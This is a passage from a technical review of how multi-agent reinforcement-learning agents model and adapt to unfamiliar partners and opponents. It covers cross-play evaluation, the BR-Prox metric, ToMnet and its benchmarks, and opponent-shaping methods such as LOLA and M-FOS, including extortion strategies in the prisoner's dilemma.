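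In visitor mode, the agents under test are in the minority and often have to notice and follow the majority's conventions. In resident mode, they are in the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few outsiders are present. Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the group's reward often did worse with unfamiliar populations than agents trained to maximise their own. They also point out that agents trained by self-play can do well only if training included behaviour similar to the background population's, so a low score may mean only that it didn't.

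In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the Melting Pot suite from about 80 scenarios to more than 250, on more than 50 substrates. They suggest that testers also record the background players' returns, because the agents under test might do well by making the background players do worse.

Another common protocol is the cross-play matrix, which covers every pairing in a set of separately trained agents. The entry in row i and column j is the average score of agent i with agent j, so the diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other entries hold the cross-play scores. The difference between the mean self-play score and the mean cross-play score is one measure of the generalisation gap. The individual entries also show which runs share a convention. For agents trained by self-play in the lever game, each off-diagonal entry is 1 if the two runs picked the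 same lever and 0 otherwise.

A low score for a pair of agents does not show which one failed to adapt, and a high average across pairs can simply mean that an algorithm settles on the same convention every time. For example, agents that all pick the 0.9-point lever score 0.9 with each other but nothing with a self-play agent, which never picks that lever.

Pairing agents from different algorithms would expose this, but it makes a fair comparison difficult. Many algorithms train an ego agent with a population of partners. Wang and colleagues note that if the test partners come from the algorithms being compared, an ego agent may meet partners it trained with, or even copies of itself, and score too high. If the testers remove those partners, they test each algorithm with a different set of partners.

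An agent meant to work with people should be tested with people, but this is expensive and nobody can repeat a test with exactly the same human behaviour. Researchers therefore often use a human proxy, a network trained to imitate recorded human play. Wang and colleagues instead train partners by rewarding them for the game's score and adding bonuses or penalties for particular events, such as picking up a plate. They train each partner together with a second agent that receives only the game's normal reward and so learns to respond to that partner's habits. They then select partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, because two partners can behave differently and still require the same response. They also include earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners. Someone still has to choose the events, and the test misses habits that those events don't describe.

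To check this method, Wang and colleagues ranked five algorithms by their scores with people in two Overcooked kitchens, then ranked them again by their scores with each kind of substitute partner. The table gives the correlation between each substitute ranking and the ranking with people, where 1 means the same order.

| Substitute for people | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
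| Partners from ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five algorithms, swapping two neighbours in the order lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, so small differences in correlation mean little. The result for self-play agents in Counter Circuit is more serious, because the algorithms that ranked first and fourth with people swapped places. Plain self-play was an easy case that came last in every ranking, and without it the correlation would be −0.8.

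### Comparing a score with the best response

Some partners make it easy to earn points and others make it hard, so an average of raw scores mixes the ego agent's ability with the partners'. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each score by what a best response earns with the same partner:

BR-Prox = (ego agent's score with the partner) / (best response's score with the partner)

BR-Prox, short for best-response proximity, is an ego agent's score with a partner divided by the score of a best response to that partner. Suppose an ego agent earns 36 points with a clumsy partner and 100 with a skilled one, while best responses earn 40 and 200. Its BR-Prox is 0.9 with the clumsy partner and 0.5 with the skilled one, so it falls further short of the achievable score with the skilled partner, even though it earns more points. The best response is itself a trained agent, and if that agent scores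 below the true best response, BR-Prox comes out too high.

This pattern appeared in Overcooked when Wang and colleagues split the test partners at their median self-play score. Current algorithms had a lower BR-Prox with the expert half, and enlarging the training population helped less with experts than with moderate partners. The researchers suspect that the algorithms produce too few varied experts to train with, even in large populations.

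Most of the methods were compared using populations of 12, 24 and 36 partners. Scores generally rose with population size, but the improvement was clear only in kitchens with several recipes, where cooks can divide the work in more ways. The larger populations also came with longer training, 100 million steps for 36 partners against 50 million for 12, so size may not be the only cause of the improvement.

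In a simulated football game with three attackers, self-play had a BR-Prox of 0.20, clearly below the six other algorithms, which had between 0.66 and 0.81. The 95% confidence intervals of the best five overlap, so the test cannot rank them.

### How a good score can mislead

Lanctot and colleagues' results also show the gap between predicting an opponent and playing well against it. A player who acts on a correct prediction wins a point, and one who acts on a wrong prediction loses half a point on average if the errors fall evenly on the other two moves. With the observer's 56% accuracy on held-out bots, a player would then win about 340 points in a 1,000-round match, but the ego agent won only 120 to 130 against them. One likely reason is that the observer only watched bots play each other. Many of the bots look for patterns in their opponent's play, so they would behave differently against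 a player exploiting them. Differences in how the two networks were trained may also explain part of the gap.

A method that can identify the other agent does not necessarily earn a high return. In two games, Papoudakis and Albrecht estimated how much information each method's code contained about which training agent the ego agent was facing. Grover and colleagues' method scored highest in both, but the autoencoder that used only the ego agent's information earned higher returns in more than half of the comparisons.

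A very able partner can give any ego agent a high score. In Asymmetric Advantages, a popular Overcooked kitchen, each cook can make and serve soup alone. Wang and colleagues found that even self-play agents did well there with unfamiliar partners, and that the algorithms' scores barely differed. Dividing by the best response doesn't remove this problem. If a partner earns 180 points alone and the best possible team earns 200, an ego agent that stands still has a BR-Prox of 0.9. Testers can detect such cases by including an idle agent in the comparison and subtracting its score from both the numerator and the denominator. They can also check beforehand whether the choice of partner matters. In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) measure how strongly the ego agent's reward depends on the other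 agents' policies, and report that this measure predicts where more varied training partners help more.

The opposite problem is a partner with whom no agent can score. In Forced Coordination, another Overcooked kitchen, one cook has the ingredients and plates while the other has the pots and the serving counter. If the cook with the ingredients never hands anything over, the team earns nothing, however good the ego agent is. If half the test partners behave like this, they halve every algorithm's average score, which looks like poor generalisation. BR-Prox for each of these partners is zero divided by zero. Wang and colleagues reduce the risk by including the game's own reward in every partner's reward, so that no partner gains from pure sabotage.

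An average score also hides the worst result. Lanctot and colleagues had Chinchilla, a family of language models from 2022, play against the 43 bots. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 198.6 points per match and the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 201.0. Against its most damaging opponent, the smaller model lost 165.4 points and the larger one only 45.8. The worst result alone is just as misleading, because a bot that plays at random rarely loses by much but doesn't win anything either. Lanctot and colleagues therefore subtract the worst loss from the average return.

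The standard form of BR-Prox can hide failures with some partners. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, which makes the figure statistically stable but discards the lowest quarter. An ego agent that fails completely with one partner in five can therefore get the same figure as an agent that never fails.

Reporting an agent's lowest score across the test pool helps, but it may score even lower against an agent outside the pool. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents to beat each bot, the bots lost 420 points per match on average, compared with 316 against the most damaging opponent in the pool.

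## How well do the models cope with unseen goals and skill levels?

Observers predict a new agent well when the training population contained agents with the same goals and abilities. They can sometimes estimate a trait whose value is slightly outside the training range. They do much worse when a familiar preference appears in a new kind of situation, or when the agent is less competent than those in the training population.

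### Goals from a known set

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave each of ToMnet's goal-seeking agents its own rewards, between 0 and 1, for the four objects in the maze. They drew these from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so nearly all of an agent's reward usually fell on one object. The agents could see the whole maze and planned by value iteration, which calculates the most reward an agent can still earn from each square.

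After seeing one complete past episode, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that matched the agent's behaviour, though the researchers describe the match only as qualitative. In a harder version, ToMnet received just one move from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved as it received more moves. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object got similar embeddings, even when the network's only task was to predict the next move.

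The fifth of agents with a high penalty for moving had preferences that were harder to infer. Suppose an agent's favourite object is worth 1 and the others nothing. Walking past the nearest object to reach the favourite is worthwhile only if the penalties for the extra steps add up to less than 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent will accept up to 99 extra steps, more than the 31 steps an episode allows, but with a penalty of 0.5 it will accept only one. An agent with the higher penalty shows its preference only when its favourite is almost as close as the nearest object, so ToMnet's uncertain predictions after an agent made only a short trip were justified.

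Almost every agent wanted one of the same four objects and received one of two penalties per step, even though the rewards were nominally varied. Training would almost never include an agent that avoided the green object and liked the other three equally. The experiment therefore shows that ToMnet can identify which of a few known goals an agent has.

### New individuals of known kinds

In the experiment with 120 training agents and 120 held-out agents, every agent was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. To earn the full reward, an agent had to step on a subgoal square and then consume its favourite object. Of the three kinds of agent, one was blind and received only its own last move and reward. The other two saw a five-by-five window of squares, and only one of those two had a memory.

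The table shows ToMnet's average loss, in nats, when it predicted the next move with and without its character net and mental-state net. A uniform guess over the five moves would have a loss of 1.61.

| Parts used besides the prediction net | Training agents | Held-out agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Character net | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Mental-state net | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.73 |

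With both nets, the generalisation gap is only 0.01. For the other two predictions (which objects the agent will consume and which squares it will visit), the loss is slightly lower on the held-out agents than on the training agents, so chance differences between the two sets are larger than any gap. The only sizeable gap appears when ToMnet has the current episode but no past ones, so past episodes seem to matter most when the agent is new.

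ToMnet also depended heavily on the right agent's past behaviour. When Rabinowitz and colleagues swapped the character embeddings between agents, the loss on held-out agents rose from 0.73 to 1.69, slightly worse than a uniform guess. In another version, they penalised the network for storing more information than it needed. Its embeddings of held-out agents then revealed a difference the researchers had not known about among sighted agents without memory, which explored by following walls. Some followed the left-hand wall and others the right.

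The paper describes the held-out agents as "novel agents which the ToMnet had never seen before". Only the individuals were new, because ToMnet had already seen their kinds and favourite objects in training. The result therefore shows that ToMnet generalises to new random seeds. It is little evidence that ToMnet would generalise to a fourth kind of agent or a new goal, although readers can easily take it as evidence for both. A stricter test would train ToMnet on two kinds and test it on the third.

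ToMnet coped with one situation that was missing from its training. In these mazes, the four objects had a one in ten chance of swapping places when an agent reached the subgoal. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent at first went on as if nothing had changed. The researchers trained a ToMnet only on episodes without swaps, then tested it on episodes with them. Its predictions of the agent's next move changed much more after nearby swaps than after distant ones, as did those of a ToMnet trained with swaps. This probably worked because agents react mainly to what is near them in episodes without swaps too.

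### Values between and beyond the trained ones

Lee and Kwon (2024), in *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested new values of a known trait in simulated traffic with 21 cars. The trait, which they call character, is a set of three weights in a driver's reward function:

reward = c₁ × (closeness to the desired speed) + c₂ × (penalty for cutting in too close) + c₃ × (penalty for pointless lane changes) + (fixed penalty for impossible moves)

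Lee and Kwon first train a single policy network, π, that takes the weights as an extra input and so can drive in many styles. To read another driver, the ego agent records what that driver observes (o) and does (a) at each step t. It then searches for the weights that make the record most probable:

ĉ = the c that maximises Σₜ ln π(aₜ | oₜ; c)

In the interpolation test, the model trained on drivers with weights from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1, then estimated the weights of drivers at 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75. The estimates were close to the true values. In the extrapolation test, it trained on weights from 0.2 to 0.8 and estimated drivers at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The paper describes the accuracy as "slightly declined", but even the extreme estimates stayed near the true values. It plots these estimates without stating an average error.

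This result is better than one might fear, but the test was favourable because the withheld values lay at most 0.2 outside a trained range 0.6 wide, and driving style changes fairly smoothly with the weights. For example, a driver with a higher c₁ keeps closer to the desired speed. The drivers also differed only in these three weights. If a driver also cared about saving fuel, no choice of c would describe that driver correctly, but the search would still return its best fit.

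The method also needs accurate observations of the other driver. Its estimates were 99.6% accurate when the observations, which range from −1 to 1, had added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Accuracy fell to 69.5% when the standard deviation was 0.3.

A wrong estimate of other drivers' weights can be worse than no estimate. Lee and Kwon also tested an ego agent that assumed every other driver had the same weights as itself. With five different characters on the road, the average reward was 2,629, compared with 3,051 when the ego agent inferred the weights. Whenever the drivers differed, this assumption also led to worse results than making no predictions. Rewards held up when the estimates were about 90% accurate.

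### Familiar preferences in new situations

Two benchmarks from 2021 test whether an observer can apply what it has learned about agents in situations that differ from training. Both borrow a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events they don't expect. The observer watches an agent behave in a consistent way. It then receives two endings, one that fits the earlier behaviour and one that doesn't, and passes if its prediction error is larger for the ending that doesn't fit. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

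Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, point out that Rabinowitz and colleagues used the same distribution of episodes for training and testing. In their own benchmark, an observer has to combine in the test what it learned separately in training. In one set of training videos, an agent moves around obstacles to a single object. In another, an agent repeatedly chooses the same one of two objects that are right next to it. In the test, the agent has to travel to its preferred object, which has swapped places with the other one.

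The researchers trained three networks based on ToMnet's design on this material. All three learned the training tasks, but none passed this test. The two recurrent networks scored about 48%, because they usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever object the agent had chosen before. The third network scored 26%, well below chance. It had learned to predict that the agent would go to the same place as before, although agents in the training videos chose objects regardless of place.

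The networks predicted efficient routes very well, scoring 99% or more on one version of the test, but they too often predicted them for inefficient agents as well. Some agents in the benchmark take a detour with no obstacle in the way, and an observer that has watched such an agent should not be surprised by another detour. The two recurrent networks scored 50% and 57% on this test, so they hardly distinguished these agents from efficient ones, while the third network scored 74%. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), which proposes a different kind of model for the same tasks, states the missing condition, that agents act efficiently "unless evidence suggests otherwise".

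*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compared a learned observer with one that has a built-in theory of agents. Its videos show agents in three-dimensional scenes jumping over walls, climbing ramps and choosing between objects. The learned observer, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet adapted to these scenes. The other, BIPaCK, contains a physics simulator and a planner, and searches for the rewards and movement costs that best explain an agent's behaviour.

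After training on every type of trial, ToMnet-G scored 90% and BIPaCK 96%, compared with 91% for a single human observer. On a type of trial left out of training, ToMnet-G's score fell to 65% and BIPaCK's to 94%. When the training left out a whole scenario, such as all the trials about efficient movement, ToMnet-G scored 71% and BIPaCK 94%.

Some of ToMnet-G's good scores came from shortcuts. In the test videos for two types of preference trial, the agent always moved away from the harder obstacle, and ToMnet-G scored 100% on both types by using this cue. It scored 57% and 67% on the two types without the cue, even though it had trained on them.

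The most striking failure came from a ToMnet-G trained only on other trials about efficient movement. In the held-out trials, the surprising video showed an agent passing through a wall, and the model rated it more surprising only 5% of the time. A ToMnet-G trained on the three other scenarios scored 85% on the same trials, so the narrow training set explains at least part of the failure.

Both observers received the exact positions of all the objects, but BIPaCK also had the advantage of a ready-made model of how objects move, which may not be available outside a simulation. The low scores on both benchmarks come from small networks trained only on the benchmarks' own videos. Shu and colleagues suggest that training on more varied scenes could help.

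### Telling a weak agent from one with another goal

Skill is harder to infer than a favourite object, because a weak agent with one goal can behave just like an able agent with another. Suppose some agents prefer a green object and others a blue one, and some can plan 20 steps ahead and others only four. Each takes the object it likes best among those it can plan a route to. In the first maze, green is three steps away and blue is ten, so a weak agent that prefers blue takes green, just as an able agent that prefers green would. In the second, the objects have changed places, so the weak agent takes blue while the able one still takes green.

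| Agent | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| Likes green, plans 20 steps | green | green |
| Likes green, plans 4 steps | green | blue |
| Likes blue, plans 4 steps | green | blue |
| Likes blue, plans 20 steps | blue | blue |

If an agent takes green in the first maze, any of the first three descriptions may be right. If all four were equally common, an observer that used those frequencies would assign blue a probability of two thirds in the second maze. An observer trained only on agents that plan 20 steps would assign green a probability of one there.

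Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't, in general, separate an agent's goals from its rationality using behaviour alone, so the observer needs assumptions about how agents make mistakes. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which an agent chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is how good the action really is and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The model treats weakness as noise added to perfect judgement, so two equally bad mistakes are equally likely.

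Real mistakes often don't fit the Boltzmann model. A beginner at chess may always capture an unprotected queen but miss a three-move sequence that wins one. The model gives these two oversights about the same probability, because each means failing to win a queen. A player who looks only one move ahead would always capture the unprotected queen and usually miss the three-move sequence.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) builds this kind of limit into the model. It represents an agent's thinking as an algorithm that improves its answer step by step, with a hidden variable, the budget, that sets how long the algorithm runs. The model infers the budget and the agent's goals together. The paper tests it on inferring where someone is going from their route, inferring what people mean from what they say, and predicting moves in human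 chess games. The model did as well as Boltzmann models or better, and the inferred budgets correlated with measures of the players' skill.

A budget has a practical advantage for unfamiliar agents, because one can run the same algorithm for longer or shorter than any training agent would. A correlation between budget and skill doesn't show that the resulting predictions would be right, and results from other work give reason for doubt. In *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, a network trained only on poor policies underestimated better ones, and ego agents in Overcooked fell further short of the best response with expert partners.

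ToMnet's experiments cover only part of this problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on agents with different fields of view, which is one kind of ability. Its embeddings clearly separated blind agents and those with a three-by-three view, but hardly separated seven-by-seven from nine-by-nine, perhaps because these agents behave so similarly that the difference rarely affects prediction. The held-out agents had the same fields of view as the training agents. The researchers also kept only the 20 highest-scoring of every 33 trained networks, so the least competent agents never appeared in the training or held-out set.

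### Acting to learn more about an agent

In the green and blue example, a third maze with both objects within four steps would show which colour the agent likes, and the second maze could show how far it plans. An observer has to wait for such situations, but an agent that can change the environment can create them. Shu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Agent Modeling by Learning to Probe*, trained a learner to do this.

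The learner watches another agent, the demonstrator, and summarises its behaviour so far in a vector m. One part of the system uses m to predict the demonstrator's next action. Another part chooses the learner's own actions, and at each step t it receives the reward

rₜ = ‖mₜ − mₜ₋₁‖²

The learner therefore gets more reward when the demonstrator does something that changes the summary. In one task, the demonstrator walks through a gap in a wall. The learner can move pieces of the wall, so it can make the demonstrator take a new route by opening another gap.

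The researchers trained the learner in a single fixed layout or, for a sorting task, on a single list of numbers. They then had it use its model of the demonstrator to do the demonstrator's job in new layouts and on new lists. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Trained probing | Random probing | Watching only (ToMnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a wall | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
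| Maze with doors and tools | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Joining coloured blocks | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sorting numbers | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 |

Probing clearly helped, but in the sorting task, changing numbers at random worked almost as well as a trained strategy, which suggests that a good part of the benefit can come from variety alone. The comparison also puts ToMnet at a disadvantage, because it had to learn from one layout or one list, whereas Rabinowitz and colleagues gave it randomly generated mazes. More varied demonstrations might have narrowed the gap without probing.

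The test varied the task but used the same hand-written demonstrator as in training. The demonstrator searched for the best plan or sorted numbers by a fixed procedure. In the block task, it had a new pair of colours to join in each episode, in both training and testing. Better predictions in new mazes therefore don't show that the learner could interpret a demonstrator with an unfamiliar goal or a lower skill level.

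Probing also hinders the other agent. The learner was never rewarded for getting in the way, but it learned to do so because an obstructed demonstrator keeps changing its plans. In the maze, it placed doors that sent the demonstrator back and forth for tools. The demonstrator followed fixed rules, taking a new route if one was open and otherwise stopping until one appeared, so it never learned to expect the next obstacle. A human partner might not tolerate this treatment, and an opponent might mislead the learner on purpose. Shu and colleagues exclude deliberate deception by assuming that the demonstrator always reveals its skills and intentions truthfully.

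## What happens when the other agent learns during the interaction?

A learning agent changes its policy during the interaction, so a model that has correctly identified its current policy will soon be out of date. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 in its first episode, and this probability falls by 0.1 in each later episode. After eight episodes, a model that weights them all equally estimates the probability at (0.9 + 0.8 + … + 0.2)/8 = 0.55, but the true probability in the ninth episode is 0.1.

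As Rabinowitz and colleagues designed it, ToMnet does not use the order of past episodes, so it would miss a steady fall in an agent's probability of cooperating, such as from 0.9 to 0.2 over eight episodes. Adding such agents to the training population would not fully solve the problem, because ToMnet could not distinguish them from agents whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9. In the ninth episode, the first kind would cooperate with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 1.0. If the two kinds were equally common, ToMnet's best prediction for either would be the average, 0.55.

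A model that reads the episodes in order could continue the trend to 0.1, but the trend must end by the tenth episode, when the probability reaches zero. What happens next depends on why the agent was changing. An agent that cooperates less because its partner never retaliates may reverse course when the partner does. If the decline follows a fixed schedule, retaliation makes no difference. The two agents have behaved identically so far, but they have different learning rules. A learning rule can be written as a function U that updates the parameters θ of the agent's policy after each episode:

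θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, events of episode k)

An agent that learns during the interaction changes its policy in response to events that include the ego agent's actions, so the ego agent influences the policy it is trying to predict. The other agent's learning rule can also be unfamiliar even when every policy it produces is familiar, and a prior that contains only fixed policies assigns zero probability to any agent that learns. It is easier to recover accurate predictions after one fixed partner replaces another, because the new partner's policy then stays the same.

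### Three ways to allow for learning

Most experiments on this problem use the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used here, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so both earn 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. In a single round, defecting always earns more. Over many rounds, cooperating can earn more if it makes the other player more likely to cooperate later.

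A naive learner treats its opponent's policy as fixed. After each episode, it takes a gradient step, a small change to its own parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. Two naive learners usually end up defecting.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learning rule called LOLA that anticipates the opponent's next gradient step. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the ego agent and the opponent, and V¹ and V² their expected returns. LOLA assumes that the opponent will change its parameters by

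Δθ² = η ∇V²(θ¹, θ²)

where the gradient ∇ is taken with respect to θ² and η is the size of the step. The ego agent then adjusts θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its return after the opponent's update. Because Δθ² itself depends on θ¹, the ego agent can choose a policy that makes the opponent's next step a helpful one. For example, if it cooperates only with an opponent that cooperates, the opponent's gradient will point towards cooperation. Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

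LOLA's basic form needs the opponent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues also built a version that estimates them from behaviour, but it still assumes the opponent takes a naive gradient step. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) instead estimates the opponent's learning step from observations. The paper also warns that an opponent in a competitive setting is not guaranteed to use the same learning approach.

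Another approach needs no formula for the opponent's update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats a long series of episodes as a single game. Each move in this game is the choice of a policy for the next episode, and its reward is the total reward that policy gets in the episode. The opponent's update between episodes is part of how the environment responds. The method, M-FOS, plays many such games, each with up to 100 updates, and learns by trial and error how its choices affect what the opponent learns.

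M-FOS doesn't have to know the opponent's learning rule, but it has to train against it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) states that the larger game is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem only if the other players' learning algorithms stay constant. In the paper's experiments, every naive learner used A2C.

Their contribution was a better way to assign credit for an action's long-term effects. A learning opponent usually updates its policy after a batch of B games played in parallel, so an action in one game affects the later episodes of all B games. Meulemans and colleagues therefore credit each action with

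(1/B) × (remaining reward in this episode of the same game) + (1/B) × (reward in all later episodes, summed over the B games)

M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. In a prisoner's dilemma with batches of 16 games, groups of agents trained against naive learners and against each other. Agents trained with the new formula cooperated with each other, while those with the same network trained by the M-FOS rule defected.

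Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, instead trained an explicit model, LeMOL, to predict how an opponent changes. One recurrent network turns the events of episode k into a summary eₖ. A second one updates a running description of the opponent,

hₖ = f(eₖ, hₖ₋₁)

and the model uses hₖ to predict the opponent's actions in the next episode. Unlike ToMnet's sum, hₖ depends on the order of the episodes, so it can register that an agent has been cooperating less and less. The training data are complete learning histories, recorded from the opponent's early attempts until its policy settles.

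Davies and colleagues tested LeMOL in a game where a defender tries to keep an attacker from reaching its goal without knowing which of two landmarks that goal is. Over 15 runs, LeMOL's predictions were more accurate and more stable than those of a version without the part that tracks the opponent's learning. Davies and colleagues describe the method as agnostic to how the opponent learns, and its design is, but every attacker in the experiment learned by the same algorithm. The results therefore show only that LeMOL can follow a learning rule it trained on.

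### Exploiting a learner

An agent that can predict how another agent learns can exploit that learning. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of extortion strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. One of them cooperates with probability 5/7 if the opponent cooperated in the last round and never cooperates otherwise. Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 point but gets a 5/7 chance of receiving 2 points in the next round, for an average net gain of 0.43 points. If the opponent learns to increase its own reward, it will therefore learn to always cooperate. It then averages 0.43 points per round, while the extorter averages 1.29, three times as much.

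Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS learned a strategy close to extortion against an opponent that always moved to its best response. They point out that a victim could in principle resist if it understood that the extorter can also change. It could refuse to cooperate until the extorter offered better terms.

The table shows how the learning rules did against each other, in average points per round for the player named on the left. Lu and colleagues used payoffs that were all 2 points lower, so the table adds 2 to their scores.

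| Player | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against M-FOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.02 | 0.48 | −0.14 |
| LOLA | 0.70 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS | 1.49 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately against each opponent, so its high scores are not evidence that it copes with unfamiliar learning rules. Its success against LOLA also depended on the training algorithm. M-FOS scored 1.27 when trained with a genetic algorithm, but with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm both players scored about 0.97, close to the result of mutual cooperation.

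### When the assumed learning rule is wrong

LOLA's scores are better evidence about generalisation, because LOLA assumes that every opponent is a naive learner. It can do well even when that assumption isn't exactly right. Foerster and colleagues entered LOLA in a round-robin tournament with several earlier learning algorithms, and it earned the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma. Against M-FOS, however, it scored −0.09, when always defecting would have guaranteed an average of at least zero.

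The wrong assumption did far more damage in the Chicken Game, in which two drivers drive towards each other and choose whether to swerve. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA tends to go straight early on to push its opponent into swerving, which succeeds against most learners. When two LOLA agents met, each treated the other as a naive learner that would give way, and they averaged −85.96 points.

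Looking further ahead can make such an error worse. Meulemans and colleagues varied the number of naive gradient steps that LOLA simulates for its opponent. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma when they simulated a few steps, but ended with low rewards when they simulated many, up to 20. Each agent had learned to extort a naive learner, and the extortion worked when the researchers trained a new naive learner against one of these policies. Their explanation is that the simulated opponent starts with the real opponent's policy and still resembles the real opponent after a few steps, but not after 20.

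### Learning within a single episode

An agent with fixed weights can also learn, by adapting to the history in its input. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this adaptation has the same effects as a learning rule that changes weights. Its players are recurrent networks that read the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma.

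Each network plays half its training episodes against another learning network and half against a fixed strategy that remembers only the previous round. Such a strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Weis and colleagues drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The networks are not told which kind of opponent they face.

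To do well against these strategies, a network has to find out how its opponent reacts. If the opponent responds only to the network's last move, cooperating lowers the network's score by 1 point in the current round and raises its expected score in the next by 2 points times the resulting increase in the opponent's probability of cooperating. Cooperating therefore raises the expected total only if that increase is above one half. The best response to an opponent that always cooperates is to defect, and to tit-for-tat it is to cooperate until the last round.

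The researchers trained some networks with A2C and others with a new method, PPI, in which the network learns to predict the rest of the game. A PPI player uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that lead to higher rewards. With both methods, the learning networks came to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see which mattered. In one version, they gave each network its opponent's identity at the start, either as the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or as a signal that the opponent was another learner. In another, they removed the fixed strategies. Both versions ended in mutual defection, so cooperation depended on having varied opponents and having to infer their identities.

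To explain this, the researchers trained the stages of the process separately. They first trained a network only against the random fixed strategies. When they tested it on particular fixed strategies, it found the best response within the episode. These test strategies came from the same class as the training strategies, so the experiment tested the network on new agents of a familiar kind.

They then froze this network's weights and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its tendency to adapt. It earned about 0.9 points per round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues do not know whether A2C found a better strategy or faced a network that was easier to exploit.

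The extorting network is outside the population that the frozen network trained on. It can use the whole history of the game, and it was trained specifically against the frozen network. But its success doesn't necessarily mean that the frozen network predicted it badly. The extortion strategy with probability 5/7 remembers only one round, so it belongs to the class of fixed strategies used in training. A network that identified this strategy perfectly would still keep cooperating, because that is the best response, and would earn 0.43 points per round. None of the fixed strategies would switch to better terms if a player refused to cooperate, so training did not reward the frozen network for refusing.

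When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting networks against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, both within episodes and through changes to the other's weights. With A2C, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. This mutual pressure may also explain why identifying the opponent prevented cooperation. A network that knows it is facing another learner can defect without adapting during the episode, so the other network has no adaptation within the episode to influence.

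These results show how cooperation can arise between networks that train together, but not that either network would cooperate with a learner that comes from a separate run or uses a different learning rule.

### Partners who adapt to each other

Mutual adaptation also causes problems when both players want the same thing. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, studied a version of Overcooked where two cooks must agree on one of three recipes without communicating. Every recipe needs an ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen, so a team that can't agree serves nothing.

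Their training has three levels. The level-0 agents are hand-written cooks that do not model their partner. Level-1 networks train with several of these cooks and learn to adapt to whichever one they meet. The level-2 ego agent then trains with a set of level-1 networks whose weights are frozen. Its partners therefore adapt to it during play, but the two sides can't develop private signals together during training. Biswas and colleagues prove that such signals cannot arise if the level-0 cooks use none and some single policy is optimal with every partner in the set.

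Private signals are a serious problem when partners learn together. Jointly trained agents succeeded in every episode with their own partner but in only 18.75% of episodes with partners from other training runs.

Nested training also outperformed ordinary training for all six network designs tested with held-out level-1 partners. The designs succeeded in 35% to 63% of episodes after training with fixed cooks only, and in 68% to 92% after nested training. The improvement was statistically significant across partners for four of the six. The existing methods had succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed cooks, so a high score with partners that don't adapt was weak evidence of success with partners that do.

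The failures occur because a network trained with fixed cooks learns to wait, see which recipe its partner has chosen, and follow. Level-1 networks committed to a recipe after their fixed partner in 85.5% of episodes. When two such networks meet, each waits for the other. The level-2 agent learned to break this deadlock by committing first, and its partner usually adopted the same recipe. It went first in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 23% to 46% for agents trained only with fixed cooks.

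In a harder version, each partner could prepare only some of the recipes. The level-2 agent learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it while watching how the partner responded. Partners who could use the ingredient typically fetched the matching one after 12 steps, and the others after 29. The level-2 agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, while agents trained in the ordinary way succeeded in 28% to 41%.

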